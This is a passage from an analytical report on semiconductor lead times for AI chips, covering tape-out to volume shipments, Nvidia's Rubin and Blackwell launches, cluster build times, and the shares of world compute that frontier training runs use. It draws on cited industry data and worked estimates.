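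So priority could probably work for all the wafers of a large run, but for packaging only if the run is of moderate size. Halving the wafer time would cut the typical pipeline time from 23.5 weeks to 17 (about four months). This is a limited exception to the rule that money and influence can't speed up the first chip. It would save about six weeks, while doubling their output share saves frontier runs five months of accumulation time in the basic case.

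### When the first version fails

All these figures assume that the first version of the chip works. Pope said on Cheeky Pint that about half of first tape-outs lead straight to production and that the others must be partly or completely repeated. A repeat may be needed because engineers made a mistake in the chip's logic or because the physical layout behaves differently from the simulation.

The designer can often correct the problem by changing only the metal layers, the wiring above the transistors. Pope put the cost at about $100,000, compared with $30 million for a new tape-out. A metal fix can also save time, because the foundry can hold some wafers back before the metal stage and finish them with the corrected masks. Pericom, which made much simpler chips, reported in 2013 that it could finish partly processed wafers in as little as five weeks. An AI chip has some 15 metal layers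 and still needs CoWoS packaging, so four months is a more realistic guess at normal speed. Repeating the whole process takes about six months, plus the time engineers need to find the fault.

Suppose half of first versions fail, and each failure is equally likely to need a metal fix, which takes four months, or a full repeat, which takes six. The average delay is then 2.5 months, although any single chip has either no delay or a delay of at least four months.

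Even when the first version of a chip works, it may have to be manufactured twice, first as samples and then in volume. A cautious company tests the samples before ordering production wafers. If the samples take 4.5 months, testing takes one month and the production wafers take another 5.4, volume chips begin to arrive about 11 months after tape-out. A company can avoid most of the extra wait by ordering production wafers before the samples come back, but it may have to scrap them if the design is faulty. Given the odds Pope gives, that is a serious risk for a new chip designer. A company that expects to sell every chip it can make has more reason to take it.

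### New processes and new equipment

The six-month figure also applies only if the foundry already runs the right process in volume. For some chips it doesn't yet, and when they are finished depends on when the process is ready for volume production.

A new process goes through a trial stage called risk production, which SemiAnalysis says generally begins a year before high-volume manufacturing. For N3E, an improved version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Five 3nm Process Technologies, Adds FinFlex For Design Flexibility* gave mid-2022 for risk production, mid-2023 for volume production and late 2023 or early 2024 for the first commercial chips. That is about 18 months from the start of risk production to the first commercial chips, after years of research. An entirely new process would normally take longer than a revision like N3E.

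The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) puts the average time to build a new factory at 18 to 24 months. TSMC broke ground on Fab 18 in 2018. A year later it began installing more than 1,300 tools, which took eight months, and the factory reached volume production in the second quarter of 2020. If a factory is full, moving a finished design to a rival foundry typically adds a year or more, according to the World Economic Forum's *When the chips are down* (2022), because engineers have to adapt the design to the new manufacturer's process.

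New lithography equipment takes even longer, and Ord puts the delay for a successor to EUV at decades. Once the first machine works, the foundry still needs many more. In 2021 SemiAnalysis calculated that ten EUV machines could support only about 15,000 wafers a month on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. A factory with the capacity of Fab 18 would need more than 50 machines.

| What is new | What has to happen before the first chips | Approximate time |
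|---|---|---|
| Only the design | Masks, wafers, packaging and tests | 4–6 months from tape-out |
| The foundry | Redesign for the new manufacturer's process, then the steps above | A year or more, plus 4–6 months |
| The process | Risk production, volume production, then packaging and tests | About 18 months from the start of risk production |
| The lithography equipment | Development and delivery of machines, then a new process | Many years, possibly decades |

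### Design work before tape-out

The lead time excludes design work, which usually takes longer than manufacturing. Architects first decide how to organise the chip. Logic designers then describe it in Verilog, a programming language for hardware, and verification engineers check the code for bugs. Physical designers use specialised software to turn the code into logic gates, then wires, then the shapes on the masks.

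Pope estimated that writing and testing the Verilog, the work most like software, takes 9 to 15 months. He expected AI to shorten this greatly, since language models already write and test ordinary code well, though AI companies have trained them much less on Verilog. He saw no clear path to a similar reduction in physical design. He described taping out a chip in one month as a goal, which MatX has not reached.

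Tool makers are working on the same stages. In February 2026 Cadence, one of the main suppliers of chip-design software, released an AI agent for logic design and verification, which XPU.pub (2026) reported under a headline about shorter design times. AI is also used in physical design. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, the founders of the AI chip-design company Ricursive described how their method for placing a chip's components went from a research idea at Google to use in chips that Google taped out. Pope knew of earlier work of this kind but said that most of the effort had gone into improving layouts rather than producing them faster.

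This is evidence that AI helps engineers, but much weaker evidence that it has shortened whole projects. Most of it comes from companies with a product to sell or money to raise. A quick project is also weak evidence that AI saved time. Pope thought Google designed its first TPU in a year or 18 months with only 20 or 30 people, long before language models could write code, though he added that the chip was far simpler than a competitive one would be today.

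If AI did cut the design time from 18 months to one, and the factory still took five months, the total would fall from 23 months to six. The factory's share of it would rise from about a fifth to five-sixths. Pope also questioned whether anyone would want a new chip every month. An operator that needs a year to fill a data centre would end up with different chips in different parts of the building.

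AI-assisted design could still shorten the wait after tape-out by catching mistakes before the chip goes to the factory. If better verification cut the failure rate for first versions from 50% to 10%, the average delay in the earlier example would fall from 2.5 months to half a month. That two-month saving is more than a developer would gain by paying for priority on every wafer.

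## Records of chip launches and new clusters

The first usable chips of a new design should be ready four to six months after tape-out, based on the factory figures, but real launches take longer. Nvidia's Rubin took about a year to go from tape-out to volume shipments, partly because chip companies normally test samples before committing to production. The table gives the main dates for Nvidia's last three generations and for Braga, an AI chip Microsoft designed for its own data centres.

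| Milestone | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin | Braga |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | No confirmed date | No confirmed date | By August 2025 | No confirmed date |
| First samples | No confirmed date | May–July 2024, to customers | By November 2025, to Nvidia | No confirmed date |
| First volume shipments | October 2022 | November 2024–January 2025 | August–October 2026 | Mass production moved from 2025 to 2026 |
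| First large cluster | September 2024 (Colossus, 100,000 chips); smaller ones earlier | By December 2025 (30,000 chips added to Colossus) | Planned for 2027 (Abilene, 400,000 chips) | No confirmed date |
| First known frontier model | November 2023 (Inflection-2) | By February 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex) | None known by November 2026 | None; Microsoft designed it for inference |

Chip companies rarely announce a tape-out, so Rubin is the only one of the four whose wait we can measure from that point. The Hopper dates start in September 2022, when Nvidia announced that the H100 was in full production and that partners would begin selling systems in October. The last row shows when developers published the models, weeks or months after training ended.

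### Rubin: a year from tape-out to volume

On 22 August 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company had taped out six new chips for Rubin at TSMC, according to TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (2025). The six chips, which Nvidia sells together in one rack, included a GPU, a central processor and several networking chips. Later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the chips were "in fab", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. If the tape-out was as recent as TrendForce's article suggests, TSMC had made the masks and started wafers within weeks, which directly supports the first claim in footnote 9.

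In November 2025, three months after Huang mentioned that the Rubin GPU had taped out, Kress told investors that Nvidia had received its first Rubin silicon and was testing it. Three months from tape-out to first silicon is very quick for a 3-nanometre chip, so either TSMC rushed the samples or the GPU taped out some weeks before Huang mentioned it.

The first production shipments came in the quarter from 27 July to 25 October 2026. Verdict reported that Rubin racks were operating at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius by late August. Counting from August 2025, the quarter ran from 11 to 14 months after tape-out, and the first racks were in use by about month 12.

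This is close to the 11 months calculated earlier for a company that tests its samples before starting production wafers. According to Tom's Hardware, 9 to 12 months is typical for a complex chip whose first version works, and a platform of several chips needs extra time to check that they work together.

Nvidia probably began producing Rubin before every test had finished. TrendForce relayed a plan for trial production in October 2025, a final design by March 2026 and mass production in the second quarter. A 3-nanometre chip takes about six months to go from wafer to finished module, so the wafers for racks running in August must have been started around January or February, before the planned date for mass production. Huang had said in January that Rubin was in "full production", although GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers* (2026) noted that the chips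 would not come out until the second half of the year.

The phrase "full production" is a poor guide to when chips become available. In August NVIDIA again described Rubin as "now in full production", while Verdict's report of the same results said it was still "ramping into" full production. A forecaster who took the January announcement to mean that chips were available would have been about seven months early.

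### Blackwell: what a design flaw cost

A design flaw can add months to a chip launch. In August 2024, Wong (2024), in *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*, relayed a report by The Information that a flaw in Nvidia's Blackwell chips would delay them by three months or longer. Large shipments were not expected before the first quarter of 2025. Nvidia would not comment on what it had told customers but said production was "on track to ramp" later in 2024.

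In its results at the end of that month, Nvidia said it had changed one of the GPU's masks to improve the yield, the fraction of chips on a wafer that work. Customers already had samples, so the design worked, but TSMC was getting too few good chips from each wafer. Nvidia now expected the production ramp to begin in the quarter from November to January.

In May Huang had told investors that production shipments would start in the quarter ending in July and ramp up the following quarter. The ramp slipped by about one quarter, and the first production shipments by perhaps two. If the new mask was for a metal layer, a one-quarter delay is slightly shorter than the four months estimated earlier for such a fix at normal speed.

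Nvidia and its anonymous critics were both roughly right about Blackwell's timing. Nvidia sold $11.0 billion of Blackwell products in the quarter to 26 January 2025, so the ramp started in 2024, but most large deliveries came around the turn of the year or later. Every buyer, whatever its share of the output, had to wait for the corrected mask.

### How quickly output climbed

Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which Nvidia called the fastest product ramp in its history, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The company had forecast the same amount in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. In May 2026, Nvidia's Kress was still describing Blackwell as the fastest launch in the company's history, according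 to Multiplayer.it's *NVIDIA conferma il debutto di Vera Rubin nel terzo trimestre 2026*.

Rubin brought in nearly twice as much revenue in its first quarter as Blackwell had in its own, but Nvidia's total data-centre revenue had tripled in the meantime. Blackwell made up about 31% of data-centre revenue in its first quarter, while Rubin made up about 19% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia reported. Rubin's ramp was therefore slower as a share of revenue, which matters more for the accumulation time because it measures how far the new design has replaced the old ones.

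These percentages give a rough length for the ramp. If a design's share of output rises linearly from zero to 100% over R months, it averages 1.5/R over the first three months. Blackwell's 31% implies a ramp of about five months, and Rubin's 19% implies about eight. Nvidia also said that Blackwell supplied nearly 70% of its data-centre computing revenue in the second quarter of shipments. A six-month ramp would give 25% in the first quarter and 75% in the second, so the six-month ramp assumed earlier fits Blackwell fairly well.

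The eight-month estimate for Rubin's ramp is consistent with the plan Nvidia gave in May 2026. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* reported first shipments in the third quarter, a volume ramp in the fourth and further increases through the first half of 2027. But if volume shipments began a month into the quarter, the same revenue would imply a ramp of less than four months. A higher price per Rubin chip would lengthen the estimate, because Rubin's share of chips would then be smaller than its share of revenue.

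The next table repeats the earlier ramp calculation with Rubin's figures: 12 months from tape-out to the first volume chips, then an eight-month ramp to constant output. As before, frontier runs need as many new chips as they already use.

| Output share | Accumulation time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the stock share | 16.0 months | 28.0 months |
| 2 times the stock share | 11.0 months | 23.0 months |
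| 5 times the stock share | 7.1 months | 19.1 months |
| 10 times the stock share | 5.1 months | 17.1 months |

Giving a run ten times the share of production still saves almost 11 months, but it no longer halves the wait. Most of the remaining wait is the year before volume shipments.

The largest Rubin cluster with a published plan is the third phase of a site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI is due to use. Epoch AI lists about 100,000 Blackwell chips in the first phase, 200,000 of an improved Blackwell in the second and 400,000 Rubins in the third. It expects the third phase in 2027, with low confidence. That could be anywhere from 17 months after tape-out, in January, to 28 months, in December, so the cluster doesn't help to choose between the rows.

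A smaller cluster could come much sooner. If each Rubin GPU, with its portion of the rack, sold for $60,000, the $20 billion in revenue from the first quarter's shipments would correspond to about 330,000 GPUs. A developer who wanted 100,000 would have needed 30% of them.

A developer would also have needed to ask for a larger share early. In November 2025, nine months before the first racks were running, Kress said that Nvidia had "visibility" of half a trillion dollars in Blackwell and Rubin revenue from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026, according to Rev's transcript, *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*. Customers had evidently settled much of the early allocation before the chips existed, so a developer that waited until launch day would have had to outbid buyers already in the queue.

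### From first shipments to a frontier model

The last row of the milestone table gives a rough check on the time between a chip's release and the announcement of a model trained on it. In November 2023, 13 months after the first H100 systems went on sale, the start-up Inflection AI announced Inflection-2, which it had trained on 5,000 H100s. In February 2026, 12 to 15 months after volume shipments of Blackwell began, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it said it had trained on Blackwell systems. OpenAI has not published how much computation the model took, and it may have trained earlier models partly on Blackwell, so this interval is only an upper limit.

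Training takes about three months and preparing a model for release takes a few more weeks, so in both cases the training run could have started about nine months after the first volume shipments. Those nine months include installing the chips and any time the developers spent on other things, so two cases are far too few to infer either company's share of output.

The number of chips needed also changes quickly. Inflection used 5,000 H100s to train one of the largest models of its day. Less than a year later, one company was preparing to train on 20 times as many.

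### Colossus and the time it saved

That company was xAI. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, came online over the Labor Day weekend at the start of September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, more than any other single AI cluster. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, wrote that "from start to finish, it was done in 122 days," which would put the start of the project in early May.

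xAI saved time by using a former appliance factory instead of putting up a new building, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a supplier's account. It then took another 92 days to double the cluster to 200,000 GPUs. NVIDIA (2024) contrasted the 122 days with the "many months to years" that systems of this size usually take, and said that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Huang later praised xAI for setting up the cluster in 19 days, a claim that HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years But Musk Did It* called a little misleading because it leaves out the rest of the project.

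xAI shortened installation, which is not part of the lead time. When the project began, the H100 had been on sale for about 19 months. TSMC had already made the masks, Nvidia had tested the samples, and production had finished ramping up. xAI did have to gather 100,000 chips, but it could draw on a mature production line instead of waiting for a new one to speed up. The four months for Colossus therefore cover only the end of the process and don't show that a new chip can reach a frontier run that quickly.

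A company can prepare the building, power and cooling while the foundry makes the chips. If volume shipments begin 12 months after tape-out, a project as quick as Colossus could start eight months after tape-out and still be ready for the first racks. Only the work done after the racks arrive would then add to the wait.

Recently reported times for that final step are short. Nvidia says that the largest cloud companies brought Rubin systems into production use in about one month, twice as fast as systems with Grace Blackwell, the previous generation. That month presumably runs from delivery to the first customers' work. It applies to finished racks at companies with buildings ready for them, and doesn't include the time taken to make the chips.

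The average chip seems to wait somewhat longer than Rubin's month. On Epoch AI's figures, perhaps 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, and the total sold had tripled that year. At that rate, the total passed 16 million about two and a half months before it reached 20 million. If nearly all the idle chips were waiting for installation, the average delay was two to three months. That is still far less time than it takes to build a typical data centre, which suggests that most buyers prepare their sites before the chips arrive.

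### How long a design stays in use

Developers keep training frontier models on a chip design for years, rather than moving to each new chip as soon as they can. Epoch AI measured the "frontier lifespan" of a chip, the time from its release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training computation when its developer published it. Epoch AI matched a database of AI models with one of hardware, which gave 149 such models and 14 commercial chip designs.

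Some of these designs may yet be used to train another frontier model, so Epoch AI left out any chip that had been used to train one in the previous seven months. It chose seven months because, for Nvidia's V100 (released in 2017) and later chips, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same design were shorter than that.

| Designs | Number | Median lifespan | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
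| V100 and newer | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3–4.5 years |
| Older than the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6–3.7 years |
| All | 12 | 2.7 years | 0.6–4.5 years |

Epoch AI gives the most weight to the newer designs because they date from the period of industrial-scale training. Developers trained an average of 9.3 frontier models on each newer design, compared with 2.1 on each older one. A wider search that covered all notable models, not just frontier ones, gave a median of only 2.1 years for nine newer designs, with a range of 0.3 to 6.5 years. This median is lower because of chips that few developers used.

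Five designs are a small sample, and Epoch AI could not identify the hardware behind 24 of 88 frontier models, although it judged that only nine of these could affect the result. Developers also announce models some time after training them, which makes the lifespans slightly too long. Leaving out chips still in use probably makes the lifespans too short, because the longest-lasting designs are the most likely to be missing.

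A median of 3.9 years is long compared with Nvidia's schedule of a new product every year. Nvidia plans to follow Rubin with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, in 2028. Frontier developers therefore train on several generations of chips at once, and a new design adds to their computing power well before it replaces the older chips. This weakens the case for treating a new chip's arrival as a sudden change.

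The figures measure the time until the last frontier model is trained on a chip, so they show how long developers can keep seeking more copies of it, but not how soon they adopt it. If training computation grows fivefold a year, it grows 125-fold in three years, so the last frontier runs on a design need far more chips than the first.

Older chips also keep their value after they leave frontier training. Wccftech reported that the price of renting an A100, which came before Hopper, rose nearly 15% in the first months of 2026, even though Epoch AI assumes that no one will train another frontier model on it. H100 rents rose 20%. By November, customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips were agreeing to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia was also still selling Hopper chips, and shipped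 $2.4 billion of them to China in the quarter when Rubin debuted. It is therefore wrong to assume that all new output is of the new design until well over a year after a launch.

### Braga, and what successful launches leave out

Microsoft's Braga chip fared much worse than Nvidia's chips. *Microsoft's own AI chip delayed six months in major setback* (Tom's Hardware, 2025), citing The Information, reports that the project was at least six months late, which pushed mass production into 2026. People on the project blamed unexpected design changes, too few staff and high turnover. New features requested by OpenAI made the chip unstable in simulations and set the project back several months, and some teams lost a fifth of their members.

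Most of this happened before the design was ready for the factory, so a lead time counted from tape-out would not include it. In January 2026 Microsoft introduced the Maia 200 chip, which press reports identify as Braga, and said it had already installed some. Its predecessor, Maia 100, had added even less to the company's computing power. Microsoft announced Maia 100 in 2023, but engineers had planned it for image processing before ChatGPT appeared, and the company used it mostly for internal tests.

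Microsoft had also been working on a chip for training, which it reportedly cancelled in early 2024. Cancelled projects have no launch date, so an average over launched chips leaves them out. Rubin is close to the best case, since it had an experienced designer, a familiar foundry and apparently no serious fault. A company designing its first or second AI chip will probably take longer.

Published accounts of clusters are selective in the same way. *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build* (Kennedy), which praises the 122-day build, discloses that the server maker Supermicro sponsored it. Companies whose clusters took two years have little reason to sponsor similar coverage. Companies are also less ready to discuss delays than successes. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huang promised large volumes of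 Rubin in July 2026 but did not address rumours that a later rack design, Kyber, had slipped from 2027 to 2028.

No one has launched an AI chip and supplied it only for frontier training. Rubin's first racks went to cloud companies that rent to all kinds of users. Anthropic's purchase is somewhat closer to this case. NVIDIA announced in November 2025 that Anthropic would initially take one gigawatt of Blackwell and Rubin systems, but Anthropic also has to use them to serve its users. The accumulation times for five or ten times the usual share are therefore calculations that can't be checked against an actual launch.

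The figure of a year before volume shipments is better supported, but it reflects Nvidia's circumstances as well as the factory's limits. Blackwell was selling as fast as suppliers could deliver it throughout this period, so Nvidia had little reason to risk starting Rubin's production wafers before the samples came back. A developer or government that urgently needed the new chips might accept that risk and get the first ones several months sooner.

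## Statistics on chip output and the share used for frontier training

The formula for the accumulation time uses the doubling time of the chip stock and the ratio of a frontier run's share of chip output to its share of the chip stock. The newest data suggest that the world's AI computing power doubles in about nine months, somewhat faster than assumed in footnote 9. A single frontier run seems to use about 0.5% to 3.5% of that computing power, so its share could increase greatly.

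### Nvidia's revenue as a proxy

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. At that rate, revenue doubles in 11.2 months (12 × log 2 ÷ log 2.1), so the 12-month doubling time still describes Nvidia's current sales growth fairly well.

Nvidia's sales growth has varied a lot. Its revenue from computing products, excluding networking equipment, rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI. Those increases correspond to doubling times of 6.7 and 8.6 months. Growth in Nvidia's AI sales later settled at around 70% a year, according to Epoch AI, a doubling time of nearly 16 months, before picking up again in 2026.

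Footnote 9 is about cumulative production, so cumulative revenue is a more direct test of the paper's figure than the growth of quarterly revenue. Nvidia's computing revenue from February 2022 to January 2025 came to $152.5 billion, and the next nine months added another $111.0 billion. At that rate of growth, the cumulative total doubles in about 11.4 months. This supports the paper's figure, provided that a dollar bought about the same number of chips throughout.

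Total data-centre revenue slightly overstates the growth in chips, because networking revenue has recently grown faster. Data-centre revenue from products other than computing was $13.0 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025 and $20.4 billion in the following nine months.

### Why revenue, chips and computing power diverge

Chip output can be measured in revenue, number of chips or computing power, and these need not grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100 equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's (about 1,979 trillion) and multiplies the result by the number of chips.

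The next table compares the third quarters of 2023 and 2024. The totals are sums of figures from a chip-by-chip dataset that Epoch AI generated in January 2026.

| | Q3 2023 | Q3 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia: chips | 400,000 | 1,066,000 | 2.7× |
| Nvidia: value of chips | $9.2 billion | $23.1 billion | 2.5× |
| Nvidia: H100 equivalents | 343,000 | 832,000 | 2.4× |
| Google: chips | 260,000 | 559,000 | 2.1× |
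| Google: value of chips | $0.7 billion | $2.1 billion | 2.9× |
| Google: H100 equivalents | 51,000 | 183,000 | 3.6× |

Google's computing power grew much faster than its number of chips because it was moving to more powerful ones. A TPU v5e counts as 0.2 of an H100, while the TPU v6e, which began shipping in 2024, counts as 0.93. Nvidia's computing power grew slightly more slowly than its number of chips in 2024 because it sold 274,000 H20s, a chip for the Chinese market that cost about half as much as an H100 but had only 15% of its peak computing power.

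Prices also differ so much between makers that their combined revenue is a poor measure of computing power. An H100 cost about $25,000. Google paid its suppliers about $4,100 for a v6e, or $4,400 per H100 equivalent, because it designs the chip itself and pays no margin to a company like Nvidia. If Google's share of production rises, total spending will grow more slowly than total computing power.

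Even for Nvidia, revenue depends more on price than on production cost. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent about $53 billion on components for AI chips in 2025, including processor dies, packaging and memory. Nvidia's computing revenue for the nine months to October was more than twice that. With margins this wide, Nvidia could raise or lower its revenue considerably by changing prices while factories made the same number of chips.

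Computing power is still growing much faster than the number of chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was 65% more than in the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled, to 2 million H100 equivalents. A factory that switched from H100s to the same number of GB200s would produce about 2.5 times as much computing power.

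H100 equivalents ignore memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal for inference. On Epoch AI's index of how well hardware runs AI agents, world capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Peak operations are a better guide to training than to inference, because training usually keeps the arithmetic units busier.

### The world stock and its doubling time

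Here are the growth rates that bear on the doubling time, all of them Epoch AI's except for Nvidia's revenue.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue, year to October 2026 | 2.1× | 11.2 months |
| World computing power, average since 2022 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| World computing power, 2025 | 3× | 7.6 months |
| World computing power, latest one-year figure (November 2026) | 2.6× | 8.7 months |
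| Computing power sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9.1 months |

The last row measures new chips, while the three above it mostly measure the accumulated stock. The stock and the additions grow at the same rate only when growth has been steady for years, and it hasn't been. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year after that. The stock kept tripling for a while because the 2023 surge started from a low base. As chips from those early years become a smaller share of the total, the stock's growth rate falls towards that of the additions.

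Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, about 4 million of them in the last quarter. A rough extrapolation, which assumes that sales then grew 2.5-fold a year, puts the total at about 31 million by the middle of 2026 and 39 million by the end of September. The September figure is about 2.5 times the 16 million of a year earlier, so the total now doubles in about nine months. On the same extrapolation, Google's TPUs made up about a quarter of the computing power sold in the third quarter of 2026.

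Epoch AI sees some sign that growth is slowing further but says the change isn't statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations, since the data end before Nvidia booked any Rubin sales.

The size of the stock is less certain than its growth. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times that estimate. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia has disclosed total shipments of its Hopper and Blackwell chips, whereas Epoch AI assigns Amazon the same 375,000 chips for every quarter of 2024. That is about a third of the number of Nvidia chips in the third quarter, but only a sixth of their computing power. The data leave out smaller designers and do not subtract retired chips.

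Overestimating every year's sales by the same proportion, such as 30%, wouldn't affect the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong only if the percentage error changed over time, for example if Epoch AI had missed a designer whose sales were growing unusually fast.

The components model also checks these sales figures against production. It calculates how many wafers, packages and memory stacks the chips would have needed and compares the result with total supply. If the sales figures were much too high, the chips would have needed more parts than existed. For 2025, Epoch AI puts the probability that the chips needed more than the total supply at about zero for CoWoS packaging and 5% for high-bandwidth memory. The check is worse at detecting sales figures that are too low, because the leftover supply could be unused capacity, stockpiles or parts used in other companies' chips.

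Nine months is therefore a reasonable central value for D, with a range of about 7.5 to 11 months. This figure is for computing power, so the formula needs no separate adjustment for faster chips.

### How much computing power one company uses

A single run's stock share is the company's share of the world's computing power multiplied by the fraction of the company's computing power that the run uses. The International AI Safety Report cites a range of 10% to 40% for a single company's share, which dates from January 2025. Google, the largest owner, held about a quarter of the world total at the end of that year, but it rents out much of its computing power or uses it for other purposes. The relevant measure here is how much computing power each AI developer can use.

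The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), in millions of H100 equivalents. SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI. The world shares are based on an assumed 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, depending on whether chips take two quarters or one to install.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 (90% interval) | World share, end of 2025 | Share of new chips in 2025 ÷ share at start |
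|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 11–15% | 1.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 10–13% | 1.4 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7–10% | 2.3 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 6–8% | 1.5 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | 4–5% | 1.1 |

The last column gives the ratio a/s for each company as a whole, calculated from growth rates as before. Anthropic's ratio is 4.7 ÷ 2, or about 2.3. OpenAI's is higher than the earlier 1.5, which came from rounded growth figures.

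These ratios are based on limited evidence. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's chip total from the data-centre power the company has disclosed, using Nvidia's sales mix to convert power into chips. An alternative estimate from OpenAI's cloud bills gives almost the same total for the end of 2025 but a much higher one for 2024, 506,000 instead of 384,000. With the alternative figures, OpenAI's chip total grew 3.2-fold and its ratio is 1.1 instead of 1.8.

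The 2025 figure for Anthropic depends on a leaked memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported spending on computing that year was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests that its chips were cheaper, most of them arrived late in the year, or the memo's estimate was too high. For DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's hardware goes to other work, such as recommending content and advertisements. The median estimate for Meta assumes that just over half of its working chips went to the lab, with a range of 33% to 80%.

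Developers' shares have probably risen since. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. In an illustrative scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic grow a third faster than the world total, which would bring OpenAI's share to about 15% to 19% by the end of 2026.

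### How a company divides its chips

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The figures are 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts when they went public. MiniMax's figure falls to 12.2% without its video models, whose training computation Denain and Wu had to guess.

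They caution that spending differs from the amount of calculation done, because chips stand idle more often during experiments than in a final run. This hardly matters for the stock share, since an idle chip assigned to an experiment still isn't available for training.

Serving users takes another large part of AI companies' computing power. OpenAI split its chips about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving more to research the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so research made up about 60% of the total. If final training runs still took about a tenth of OpenAI's research budget in 2025, they used about 5% of all its computing power.

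That 5% is an average over the year, but a run needs its chips all at once. A three-month run that used the whole year's allowance would occupy 20% of the company's chips while it lasted. The figure for a typical run is probably lower, because the allowance covers several released models. With a world share of 11% to 15%, OpenAI's largest run would use between 0.55% (11% × 5%) and 3% (15% × 20%) of the world's working chips.

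The leading company's run in Dean's forecast, the example used in earlier sections, had a stock share of 3.6%. That is a little above this range, mainly because Dean assumed that 40% of the company's computing power went to training.

The five developers' combined share of about 40% implies that all frontier runs together use 2% to 8% of the chip stock. The figure would reach 8% only if all five were in the middle of their largest runs at the same time.

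### Checking the share against known runs

Another way to find the stock share is to divide the number of chips used in a known run by the number that existed at the time. Developers rarely publish how many chips a run used, but Meta has for two large models. It trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s and the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000, according to Epoch AI.

For Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model and the largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, the number of chips follows from its estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. Suppose it achieves 30% of that in practice, and that training took 90 days, or 7.78 × 10⁶ seconds. Then

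number of chips = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 217,000

This is close to the 200,000 GPUs that Colossus had by February 2025, so the assumptions are plausible. A longer run would have needed fewer chips, and so would training in an 8-bit format, which is up to twice as fast.

| Run | Chips | World stock (H100 equivalents) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,000 | 2.5 million, March 2024 | 0.6% |
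| Llama 4 Behemoth | 32,000 | 6.7 million, end of 2024 | 0.5% |
| Grok 4 | about 217,000 | about 9 million, March 2025 | 2.4% |

The world totals count chips sold. If a quarter to a third of those chips were not yet installed, each share would be about a third to a half higher when calculated from installed chips alone.

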